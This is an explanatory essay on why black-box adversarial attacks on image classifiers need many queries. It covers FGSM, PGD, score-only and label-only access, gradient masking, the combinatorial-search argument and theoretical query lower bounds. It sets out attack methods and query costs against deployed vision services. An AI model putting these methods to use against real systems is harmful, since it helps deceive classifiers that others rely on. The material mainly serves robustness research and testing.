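# Why black-box adversarial attacks need so many queries

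## What an attacker can see, and what a query buys

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. The standard case is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. The attacker changes the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice, and the network mislabels a picture it had labelled correctly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces such attacks on spam filters back to 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) later reported the same weakness in deep neural networks and gave the altered input its usual name, adversarial example.

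How hard the attack is depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute how every pixel affects the error, and usually needs only about 20 steps of computation per image. An attacker who can't see inside the network has to learn the same thing through queries, each of which means sending the model one image and reading its output. These black-box attacks have taken from a few hundred to a few million queries per image.

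### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the original image, as a list of d numbers, and y for its correct label. The loss L(x, y) is a number that measures how wrong the model is. It is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that solves

maximise L(x′, y) subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i from 1 to d.

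The perturbation limit ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker may make to any one value. This measure of change is called the maximum norm, and other norms, such as Euclidean distance, can be used instead. The limit is a crude way to require that a person would not notice the change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call norm limits a highly restrictive way to represent real threats, but keep them because the limits are exact and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

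Inception v3 will serve as a running example. It is a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. It takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) uses the same figure for this model. Experiments often set ε to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

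Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the label they wanted and looked for the smallest change that produced it. Both versions are still in use. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports that the smallest-change version takes significantly more queries, so it is unsafe to compare query counts across the two.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, and ImageNet has 999 of them for each image. A targeted attack succeeds only with one wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, so the attacker minimises the loss for that label instead of maximising it for the correct one. Targeted attacks take many more queries. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran one black-box method both ways on Inception v3 with ε at 0.05. It averaged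 722 queries for untargeted attacks and 7,485 for targeted ones.

### What a gradient gives

The gradient of the loss is a list of d slopes, one for each input value. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that value rises and all the others stay where they are:

g = ∇L(x, y) = (∂L/∂x₁, ∂L/∂x₂, …).

For a small change δ, the new loss is close to the old loss plus a sum with one term per input value:

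L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Each term in this sum depends on only one pixel value, and the maximum norm caps each δᵢ separately. The attacker can therefore maximise the whole sum by maximising each term on its own, raising a value by ε where its slope is positive and lowering it by ε where its slope is negative. One gradient determines all 268,203 choices. It also takes little computation, because backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train the network, computes every slope in a single backward pass.

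Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

They also explained why such tiny changes can have a large effect. If the slopes have average size m and every change has the right sign, the loss rises by roughly ε × m × d. The limit ε stays fixed while d grows with the number of pixels, so in a large image many negligible changes add up to a big one. With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel and the expected effect is zero. If all slopes were equally large, random signs would typically move the loss by only 1/√d of the full amount, about one part in 518 for the running example, and half the time in the wrong direction.

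FGSM relies on the straight-line approximation across the whole permitted range, and a deep network's loss curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard white-box attack, takes many short steps instead. (For the attacker it is really an ascent, since the loss goes up.) Its update rule is

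xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls any value that has strayed beyond ε back to the limit. The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the limit. It computes the gradient there, moves every value by α in the direction of its slope, projects, and computes a fresh gradient at the new point.

In their ImageNet experiments, Moon and colleagues ran the attack for 20 steps of size 0.01 with ε set to 0.05, so a value could reach its limit in five steps. The other fifteen let the attack reverse direction on any value whose slope had changed sign. The attack fooled Inception v3 on 99.9% of 10,000 images, and on 99.5% even with ε cut to 0.01.

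Few steps suffice because the loss has many separate peaks within the limit, but they are of similar height. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around single images. The runs ended far apart but at nearly equal values of the loss, which levelled off after a small number of steps. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks. The conjecture is unproven, and the evidence comes from experiments on two sets of small images, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. By contrast, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) repeats the common finding that FGSM understates how vulnerable a model is in the worst case.

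Twenty steps is customary, but some cases need more. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on adversarial examples to make it resistant. An attack with 40 steps from one starting point left it 93.2% accurate, while 100 steps from each of 20 starting points lowered its accuracy to 89.3%. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, Moon and colleagues used 200 steps, each a tenth as long. To check that an attack uses enough steps, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number and confirming that the success rate does not rise.

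### What is left without one

NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send queries. Services differ in what they return for a query. Some return the model's probabilities or scores for all classes (score access), some return only the chosen class (label-only access), and others return scores for only the few highest classes.

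In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how much the attacker's level of access matters by running targeted attacks on Inception v3 at each level, all with ε at 0.05.

| Access | What one query returned | A service of this kind in 2018 | Median queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 probabilities | Clarifai's detector of indecent images (two classes) | 11,550 | 99.2% |
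| Top score only | The top class and its probability | Google Cloud Vision (up to ten classes) | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| Label only | The top class | Google Photos (an ordered list of labels) | 2.7 million | 90% |

These counts are out of date, since later methods need far fewer queries, and the label-only count is based on only 100 images. The three rows also come from different algorithms, so the gap of more than 200 times between the top and bottom rows partly reflects how immature label-only attacks were in 2018. The rows are in the order one would expect from how much information each query returns.

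The thousand probabilities returned by a query all describe the model at a single point. An attacker normally combines them into one number, the loss at that point, and needs the loss at a second point to estimate a slope. In the running example, estimating one gradient by changing each of the 268,203 input values in turn would take 268,204 queries, including one at the starting point. At that rate, 20 steps of PGD would take about 5.4 million queries. A white-box attacker gets all 268,203 slopes from one backward pass.

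Label-only access gives an attacker even less information. Most small changes to an image don't change its label, so the attacker learns little from most queries. Queries become more informative near the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the model switches from one class to another. Even there, an untargeted attacker usually learns only whether the label changed.

### Why queries are the currency

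An attacker with unlimited free queries could put up with all this, but most real attackers cannot. Services charge for predictions and take time to return them, and Ilyas and colleagues name money and time as the two resources that limit queries. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, adds providers' rate limits and the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion, since thousands of nearly identical images from one account look unusual. It also describes an exception, in which a company may ship a model to the customer's own machine inside an encrypted enclave, a protected part of the processor. The customer cannot read the parameters there but can query the model without limit.

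Experiments represent all these pressures with a single number, the query budget. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines it in the usual way, as the largest number of queries an attacker may make on one input before the attempt counts as a failure. Papers usually average queries over successful attempts only, so an attack that also succeeds on difficult images, just inside the budget, can have a higher average than one that fails on them. The average should therefore be read alongside the success rate. In *Prior Convictions*, by Ilyas and colleagues, an older attack averaged 1,735 queries and failed on 22.2% of the images, while a newer one averaged 1,781 and failed on 11.6%. On the images where the older attack had succeeded, the newer one averaged only 1,214 queries.

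### Why testers give up the gradient on purpose

Black-box attacks are also used by people who test whether a defended model is robust. They own the model and can compute its gradient, but they run black-box attacks as well because a gradient can mislead. Some defences make the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples without removing them, an effect known as gradient masking. For example, when a network's internal units saturate, small changes to the input barely change the output, so the gradient shrinks towards zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

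Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, is the best-known example. It cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Wieland Brendel and colleagues ran a label-only attack on such networks and found adversarial examples with changes about the same size as those for undefended networks. Gradient-based attacks also returned to almost 100% success once attackers applied them to the network's raw scores, before the final step that turns those scores into probabilities.

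Carlini and colleagues made this into a rule for testers. A gradient-free attack has less information than a gradient-based one, so it should nearly always do worse, and where it does better the gradients are probably masked. The rule needs some judgement when the margin is small. On a network trained with adversarial examples to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the black-box method of Moon and colleagues succeeded on 48.0% of images and white-box PGD on 47.2%. PGD was run once, for 20 steps, and a few more steps or restarts might well have closed the gap.

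Some black-box attacks are easier to mislead than others. Gradient masking can also mislead methods that estimate the gradient from scores. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue for random search partly for this reason, since it proposes a random change and keeps it only if the loss improves. Any method that uses scores struggles if the model rounds them. Label-only attacks need the most queries, but a defence is less likely to block them by accident. In 2019, gradient-free attacks still failed mainly against models with built-in randomness, which can answer the same query differently each time.

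## The argument that the best update is a combinatorial search

A common explanation for high query counts is that an attacker without a gradient faces a combinatorial search for the best of a huge number of combinations of pixel changes. This is partly right, but it mixes several different difficulties, and the number of combinations, 2 to the power of the number of pixels, is a poor guide to how many queries an attack needs.

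### Three ways to lack a gradient

Under score access the model has a gradient and the attacker simply cannot read it. The attacker can still measure it piece by piece. For any direction v and a small step h, two queries give the directional derivative, the rate at which the loss changes along v:

(L(x + hv, y) − L(x, y)) / h ≈ v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + …

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) points out that with d such measurements, in linearly independent directions, the attacker can solve a system of linear equations for the whole gradient. This involves no combinatorial search and is difficult only because d is large.

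Label-only access is different because the output is a step function. It stays constant while the image remains inside one class's region and jumps at the decision boundary, which is why *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) likens it to the Heaviside function, which steps from 0 to 1. The gradient of a step function is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, call the resulting problem "combinatorial in nature". Even a white-box attacker faces this problem with decision trees, which have no useful gradient because they classify by a series of yes-or-no thresholds.

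The same paper also offers a way out. The attacker stops asking which label a point gets and asks how far the image must move in a direction θ before its label changes:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a label other than y.

To find this distance, the attacker steps outwards along θ until the label changes and then halves the interval repeatedly. Ten halvings narrow it about a thousandfold. A slightly different direction usually gives a slightly different distance, so g is usually continuous and the attacker can estimate its slopes. An attacker who sees only labels therefore needs several queries for each value, where a score would take one, but doesn't have to do a combinatorial search.

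Discrete choices can also be part of the attack's own update rule. Square Attack, the random search method of Andriushchenko and colleagues, repaints a random square of the image in one of eight colours, with each colour channel up or down by ε, and keeps the square only if the loss rises. Tuning this rule by backpropagation requires the gradient of the final loss with respect to the rule's settings. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, found that this gradient is hard to obtain because the rule rounds the square's side to a whole number of pixels and picks its colour from a list. The keep-or-reject step, repeated over hundreds or thousands of queries, also makes any gradient through the whole attack very noisy. They let squares have fractional sizes during training, replaced the colour pick with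 a smooth approximation in the backward pass, and trained each proposal only to raise the loss immediately, ignoring its effect on later steps.

All that tuning was done beforehand on a white-box model, so it used no queries to the target. The obstacle was a property of the attack, not the target model. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes a newer learned attack that fits a small network to the results of past queries and backpropagates through that network instead of the target.

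### From a box to its corners

The version of the argument that most needs an answer comes from Moon and colleagues, because it applies to score access, where the loss is smooth and the attacker can measure it. They start from the straight-line approximation behind FGSM. With p for the number of values the attacker can change (they call these pixels, though a colour image has three values per pixel), the attack becomes

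maximise g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₚδₚ subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every i.

This is a linear programme, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints. The permitted changes form a box, which is a square for two pixels and a cube for three. A linear function has no peak inside a box, so moving in a direction that increases it leads to a wall, then an edge, and finally a corner. Some corner is therefore always among the best solutions, and at a corner every value has changed by exactly +ε or −ε.

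Real attacks end up near corners too. When Moon and colleagues ran white-box PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10, most of the changes lay at the limit. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and found that 70.43% of the changes were at +ε or −ε. Almost 30% were smaller, though some of those may be changes to values too close to black or white to move by the full ε.

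The loss does not have to be linear for its maximum to be at a corner of a box. It only needs to be convex (curving upwards) across the box. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) makes the weaker point that a loss that is convex across the permitted range has its maximum on the boundary, and reports that such convexity emerged within a few passes through the training data.

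Moon and colleagues therefore discard the inside of the box. Let S be the set of pixels that the attacker raises by ε, while lowering all the others by ε. The attack is then a choice of S:

maximise F(S) = f(x + ε Σ eᵢ [i in S] − ε Σ eᵢ [i not in S]),

where f is the loss and eᵢ stands for an image that is 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. Each pixel is either in S or out of it, so there are 2ᵖ possible sets. For the running example, with p = 268,203, that is a number of 80,738 digits. Even so, it is a large reduction. With ε at 0.05, an ordinary image file allows 25 brightness levels for each value (12 up, 12 down and unchanged), and the corner formulation leaves two. It also frees the attacker from choosing a step size or a learning rate.

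But the approximation that puts the answer at a corner also identifies the corner. FGSM reaches it by taking the sign of each slope separately. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly call this property separability. Writing qᵢ for the sign of the change to pixel i,

max over all q of (q₁g₁ + … + qₚgₚ) = (max over q₁ of q₁g₁) + … + (max over qₚ of qₚgₚ).

The left side is a single choice among 2ᵖ options, while the right side is p separate choices between two options. The search is truly combinatorial only if the best change to one pixel depends on the changes to others.

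### Diminishing returns, and a counterexample with two pixels

Moon and colleagues did not propose to search all the corners. They looked for structure that would make a step-by-step search reliable, and the property they considered is submodularity, or diminishing returns. Define the gain from adding pixel e to a set as Δ(e | S) = F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S). The function F is submodular if, whenever A is contained in B and e is in neither,

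Δ(e | A) ≥ Δ(e | B).

A set function F is submodular if the gain from adding an element never increases as the set grows, much as a second smoke detector in a room adds less safety than the first. If F never falls as the set grows, a greedy method that always adds the element that increases F most reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best value for sets of a given size. If F can fall but is never negative, a local search that adds and removes elements reaches at least a third of the best value.

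Moon and colleagues show that a classifier's loss need not be submodular. In their example, the model takes two pixels as input, the image is (0, 0), ε is 1, and the loss is log(1 + e^(x₁ + x₂)).

| Pixels raised | Altered image | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (−1, −1) | 0.13 |
| Pixel 1 | (1, −1) | 0.69 |
| Pixel 2 | (−1, 1) | 0.69 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2.13 |

Raising pixel 2 increases F by 0.57 if pixel 1 is down and by 1.43 if pixel 1 is up. The gain is larger when pixel 1 is already up, so F is not submodular, and the guarantees that depend on submodularity do not apply.

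The loss in this model lacks diminishing returns, but the attack is still trivial. Raising either pixel always increases the loss, so an attacker who starts with both pixels down and tries raising each in turn finds the best corner in three queries. The pixels seem to interact only because the loss is a nonlinear function of their sum, x₁ + x₂. Since the loss always rises with the sum, both are greatest at the same corner.

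For losses that are only approximately submodular, Moon and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, with a correction for the worst interaction. The correction includes a factor that can grow with the square of the number of pixels, so on a large image even a tiny interaction can make the guarantee meaningless. Experiments provide a better reason to trust such methods. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, greedy and local search reached about the same loss as white-box PGD.

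### What the number of corners proves

Moon and colleagues state that finding the exact best corner is NP-hard because exhaustive search takes 2ᵖ queries. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem.) This reason doesn't support the claim, because the number of queries exhaustive search takes only puts an upper limit on the problem's difficulty, and proving hardness requires a lower limit. The linear loss has the same 2ᵖ corners, but its best corner is easy to find.

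Other papers support the statement better. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking the robustness of networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, is co-NP-complete under the maximum norm. The proof encodes logic puzzles as networks, so a fast way to find the worst perturbation would also solve the puzzles. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) cites a related 2017 result by Katz and colleagues on the exact worst-case loss of piecewise-linear networks.

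These theorems apply even to an attacker who knows every weight in the network. This white-box attacker faces the same hard problem but still succeeds in about 20 steps, because it needs only a wrong label, not the worst possible perturbation. The hardness of the problem therefore can't explain why black-box attacks need thousands of queries when white-box attacks need so few steps.

NP-hardness also measures computing time, which is separate from the number of queries. In the NP-hard problem *MaxClique*, the goal is to find the largest group of people in a network who are all linked to each other. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) explains how to solve it with few queries. The searcher asks about each pair once, works out the answer offline, however long that takes, and submits it. For 100 people this takes at most 4,951 queries, although there are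 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups.

The number of queries a search needs depends on what each answer rules out. Suppose that one corner fools the model and all the others return exactly the same loss. Each failed query then eliminates only that corner. The best possible strategy is to try corners in random order, which takes 2ᵖ⁻¹ + 0.5 queries on average. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes that no hill climber, evolutionary algorithm or other black-box method can avoid exponentially many queries on this problem. For a linear loss, p + 1 queries always suffice. With 30 pixels, the first problem takes about 537 million queries on average, and the linear one takes at most 31.

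An attacker who searches badly can need exponentially many queries even on a linear loss. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who draws corners at random until one has a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the gradient. If all slopes were equally large, that would mean getting 55% of the signs right. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, their formula gives about 15 trillion draws for an even chance of success. This is an overestimate, and a normal approximation gives nearly 50 million, but both figures grow exponentially with dimension. An attacker who instead flips signs one at a time and keeps the improvements avoids this growth, and on a linear loss would find every sign in 3,073 queries.

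### An attack on three pixels

Take an image of three pixels and write s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the signs of their changes, each +1 or −1. Suppose the loss is

L = 6 + 3s₁ − s₂ + 2s₃.

The attacker starts at one of the eight corners, with all three pixels down, and flips the pixels one at a time, keeping a flip only if the loss rises. The last two columns of the table show the same attack with an added interaction, 4s₂s₃, which rewards moving pixels 2 and 3 in the same direction.

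| Query | Signs tried | Linear loss | Decision | Loss with interaction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − − − | 2 | Start | 6 | Start |
| 2 | + − − | 8 | Keep | 12 | Keep |
| 3 | + + − | 6 | Undo | 2 | Undo |
| 4 | + − + | 12 | Keep | 8 | Undo |

On the linear loss, the attacker finds the best corner, which has a loss of 12, in four queries. It doesn't need to query the other four corners because each flip reveals the sign of one slope, and that sign is the same everywhere.

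With the interaction, the attack stops at + − −, also with a loss of 12. Flipping any one pixel from there lowers the loss, so further passes change nothing. The corner + + + has a loss of 14, but to reach it the attacker has to flip pixels 2 and 3 together, and the attacker can't identify that pair from the four answers. Three pixels give only three pairs to try, but the running example has about 36 billion pairs, and larger groups could matter as well.

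A weak enough interaction between pixels does not increase the number of queries needed. If the 4 is replaced by a number c, raising pixel 2 changes the loss by 2(−1 + cs₃), which is negative for either value of s₃ as long as c is between −1 and 1. In general, if each pixel's slope outweighs all its interactions combined, the right sign for that pixel never depends on the others, and p + 1 queries are still enough. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* gives the same limit of p + 1 queries for all monotone functions, which always rise when more pixels have the right sign. The two-pixel counterexample of Moon and colleagues is monotone.

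### How strongly real pixels interact

Whether image classifiers resemble the linear case depends partly on the perturbation limit ε. In a smooth loss, the effect of one pixel's slope shrinks in proportion to ε, while the effect of an interaction between two pixels shrinks faster, in proportion to ε². The loss therefore tends to be closer to linear when ε is small, although many tiny interactions can still add up.

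*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured how far the loss departs from a straight line between randomly perturbed versions of an image, using 10,000 ImageNet images and an ε of 4/255. The departure was about a hundred times smaller in two models trained for robustness than in a normally trained one. Random perturbations may miss the directions in which the loss curves most, so these figures are more useful for comparing models than for bounding the departure an attacker would encounter.

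Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, argue that the problem has many separate local optima. They ran a local search on each image from many random seeds. The search raised one randomly chosen value at a time until the model changed its answer, then shrank each change as far as it could. Different seeds gave different perturbations. This is weak evidence that pixels interact, because the search stops raising values at the first misclassification. Suppose 20 pixels each add one unit to a linear loss, and ten units change the label. Different seeds would then stop with different sets of ten pixels, even though no two pixels interact.

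The many PGD runs by Mądry and colleagues are better evidence of separate peaks, because each run raised the loss as far as it could. But the peaks were nearly equal in height, so an attacker who finds any one of them does almost as well as one who finds the highest.

Testing every combination of changes within a pixel accounts for interactions between its colours, but not for interactions between pixels. The attack of Wang and colleagues tests all eight combinations of +ε and −ε for a pixel's three colours before moving to the next pixel. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 queries, compared with 3,073 for flipping each value once. Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated passes approach the global optimum, but they prove only that the method reaches a point that no change to a single pixel can improve. The three-pixel example shows that such a point can be far from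 the best.

### Text is discrete from the start

For images, the choice between +ε and −ε is a convenient way to state the problem. Image files store whole numbers, but the steps between them are small enough for a gradient to guide the attack. A text attacker has to choose among separate words, since nothing between "lunch" and "brunch" would pass as a word to a reader. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) describes the usual procedure. The attacker first lists acceptable substitutes for each word and then decides which substitute, if any, to use in each place.

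If each of 20 words has four substitutes, there are 5²⁰ versions of the sentence, about 95 trillion. That count alone doesn't prove that finding the best version is hard, but *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that it is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers. The proof starts from subset sum, the problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. This result again concerns computing time rather than the number of queries.

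Lei and colleagues also show that the difficulty disappears if a linear approximation replaces the classifier's output. The effect of a set of substitutions is then a sum with one term per word. An attacker who can only send queries could measure each of the 80 substitutions separately, which takes 81 queries including one for the original sentence, and then combine the best ones.

The approximation is less reliable for text. Networks represent words as lists of numbers, and the lists for two synonyms can lie far apart, so a substitution is a jump that no ε keeps small. Lei and colleagues blame this, along with the kinks in ReLU units, for the poor results of earlier gradient-based attacks on text. A gradient therefore helps a text attacker less, and some of the search remains even with white-box access. Diminishing returns, or submodularity, can take the place of linearity in special cases.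 Lei and colleagues prove it for two simplified kinds of text network, so greedy substitution has the 63% guarantee on both. One of them is a convolutional network without its final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities.

### A cost in proportion to dimension

For images and losses that are close to linear within the limit, the argument supports only a query count proportional to the number of pixels. In the running example, flipping every value once takes 268,204 queries, exactly as many as estimating one full gradient by changing each value in turn, because both procedures measure every value separately. Restating the attack as a choice among corners therefore saves no queries by itself, but it lets the attacker keep each improvement along the way and stop as soon as the label changes.

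Stopping early matters a great deal because an attack can succeed while most of the signs are still unknown. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly gave FGSM partly wrong signs on three networks, using 1,000 images for each. Correct signs for the 30% of values with the largest slopes were enough to fool the networks about 70% of the time. A black-box attacker doesn't know in advance which slopes are largest, so this result doesn't mean it could save 70% of its queries. Moon and colleagues saved far more than that by changing whole blocks of neighbouring pixels together. They averaged 722 queries on Inception v3, which is less than one for every 370 input values.

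## What theory proves about the number of queries

On a linear loss, an attacker who flips pixels one at a time finds the best corner in d + 1 queries. A lower bound, which is a proof that every possible method needs at least a certain number of queries, would settle whether a cleverer attacker could use far fewer than d + 1. Most such proofs come from zeroth-order optimisation, the study of methods that use a function's values but never its gradient. In these proofs, the method has unlimited computing time and can choose each query based on all earlier replies. But it must succeed on every function in a stated class, so a single hard function is enough to establish the bound.

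These methods minimise by convention, so an attacker who wants to raise the loss L can minimise −L. We write a for the accuracy, meaning how far the final value may lie above the true minimum, because ε already stands for the perturbation limit. "Of order" means that a constant factor is left out. A lower bound for a narrow class of functions, such as convex functions, also holds for every class that contains it.

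### Noisy replies

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied strongly convex functions, which curve upwards in every direction at least as fast as some fixed bowl. Each query returns the function's value plus fresh random noise with variance σ². They proved that after T queries, even the best method has an expected error on some function of at least

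c · √(dσ²/T),

where c does not depend on d or T. Reaching accuracy a therefore takes at least order dσ²/a² queries. With noisy gradients, the error on the same functions falls in proportion to 1/T, so order 1/a is enough.

Jamieson and colleagues also studied yes/no comparisons, in which each query compares two points and the reply is only which has the lower value. Noise makes some replies wrong, most often when the two values are close. With Gaussian noise, the lower bound on the error is again proportional to √(d/T), so a comparison is nearly as useful as a numerical reply. Their method uses only comparisons and matches the bound's dependence on T, though its error is larger by a factor of about d. If replies are right with some fixed probability above one half, however close the values are, the lower bound on the number of queries falls to order d · log(1/a).

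The proof places the minimum at one of 2^(d/8) corners of a box, chosen so that any two differ in at least d/8 coordinates. A method that gets close to the minimum has in effect identified the corner, which takes d/8 bits of information, or about 33,500 bits for the running example. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to d, and noise multiplies it because each noisy reply provides only a small fraction of a bit.

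Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, allowed queries in pairs that share the same noise, as when a simulation runs twice with the same random inputs. Subtracting one value from the other then removes much of the noise. Their method picks a random direction z and a small step u, and estimates the gradient as

ĝ = z · (F(x + uz) − F(x)) / u.

On average ĝ equals the gradient, but its squared length is about d times too large because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Averaging out the excess takes d times as many steps, so the method needs on the order of d/a² pairs, whereas a method with gradients needs on the order of 1/a² steps. Duchi and colleagues proved that no method using pairs can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Taking m values per step with shared noise cuts the number of steps by a factor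 of m, so the total number of values stays the same. If values come one at a time with independent noise, the worst case rises to the order of d²/a².

One version of this bound fits the attacker's problem unusually well because it covers linear losses inside a box defined by the maximum norm. Linear losses have no interactions between pixels, so they pose no combinatorial difficulty. But with d pairs of queries or fewer, the method still falls short of the best corner for some loss in the class, by at least a twelfth of the largest gain the class allows. Noise alone is therefore enough to make the required number of queries proportional to dimension.

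### Exact replies

Most classifiers return the same scores every time for the same image, so these bounds do not apply to them. Bounds are harder to prove for exact scores because a single real number can hold any amount of information.

Take a linear loss on three pixels whose slopes are each +1 or −1. An attacker who already knows the loss of the original image changes the pixels by 1, 2 and 4 units. The loss then changes by an odd number between −7 and 7, and each of the eight possible numbers comes from a different combination of signs. One further query reveals all three signs. In exact arithmetic the same trick would reveal all 268,203 signs at once, with each change twice the last and the whole set scaled down to fit the limit. Counting the numbers returned therefore gives no lower bound, as Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization*,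 point out. (Real computers round. A 32-bit number has room for at most 32 signs.)

For a long time the best lower bounds for exact values were no higher than those for methods with gradients. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, closed most of the gap. For convex functions of bounded slope on a ball of radius 1, they proved that every method, randomised or not, needs at least

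c · d · min(d, 1/a²) / log(min(d, 1/a²))

queries to succeed half the time. Two known methods together match this up to logarithms. One uses random pairs and takes order d/a² queries, and the other, from 1996, takes about d² and suits high accuracy. The better choice changes at a = 1/√d, which is about 0.002 in the running example. At an accuracy of 0.1, d/a² is about 27 million, where gradients would need order 100 steps. The constant c is unknown, so these figures show only how the cost scales.

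The proofs avoid the problem of infinite digits in one of two ways. If the method is deterministic, the proof can use a resisting oracle, an imaginary opponent who answers queries without first choosing a function, like a dishonest hangman player who keeps changing the word to fit the letters already on the board. The opponent chooses the reply that reveals the least, but all the replies together must fit at least one function in the class. A deterministic method always makes the same queries after the same replies, so the function left at the end would have produced the same exchange.

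That opponent doesn't work against a randomised method, because the function has to be fixed before the method draws its random numbers. Proofs for randomised methods therefore use Yao's principle. If every deterministic method fails often, on average, over functions drawn at random, then so does a randomised method, because it is a random mixture of deterministic ones. There must then be at least one function on which it fails often.

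Zhang and colleagues draw k random directions a₁, …, aₖ and use the function

f(x) = the largest of ⟨a₁, x⟩, …, ⟨aₖ, x⟩,

where ⟨aᵢ, x⟩ is the usual inner product. Its minimum is around −1/√k. The largest of k numbers is never below their average, so a point near the minimum has to lie opposite the sum s of all k directions. The proof follows the best available estimate of s as replies come in. A reply can have endless digits, but on average it increases the squared length of that estimate by at most order (log k)/d, and a good answer needs a squared length of order k. That takes order dk/log k replies, and setting k close to min(d, 1/a²) gives the bound.

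### When dimension and accuracy multiply

A network's loss is not convex, and finding the lowest point of a general nonconvex function can take exponentially many queries. Theorists therefore usually settle for the easier goal of finding a point where the gradient's norm is at most a. For smooth functions of d variables, known methods can reach such a point in on the order of d/a² queries if each query returns an exact function value.

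It was unclear whether the number of queries had to grow with the product of d and 1/a². Proving separately that a method needs order d queries and order 1/a² queries shows only that it needs the larger of the two. A method might need order d queries only once, to learn which directions matter, and then reuse that knowledge for the rest of the search.

Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, proved that no method can do this on every function. When queries return exact values, the lower bound on the number of queries is of order d/a², even for randomised methods. If each query instead evaluates one of many random functions whose average is the target, the lower bound is of order d/a⁴. Both bounds hold when d is large compared with 1/a².

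The hard function has order 1/a² stages, each with its own hidden direction. Completing a stage moves the centre of a bowl-shaped dip a fixed distance along that direction, and the term that leads to the next stage stays at exactly zero until a query lands near the new centre. To land there, the method must learn the hidden direction fairly accurately, which takes order d queries with exact values. The next direction is new, so nothing learned so far helps to find it. Any point with a small enough gradient lies beyond the last stage, even if the method never queried that point.

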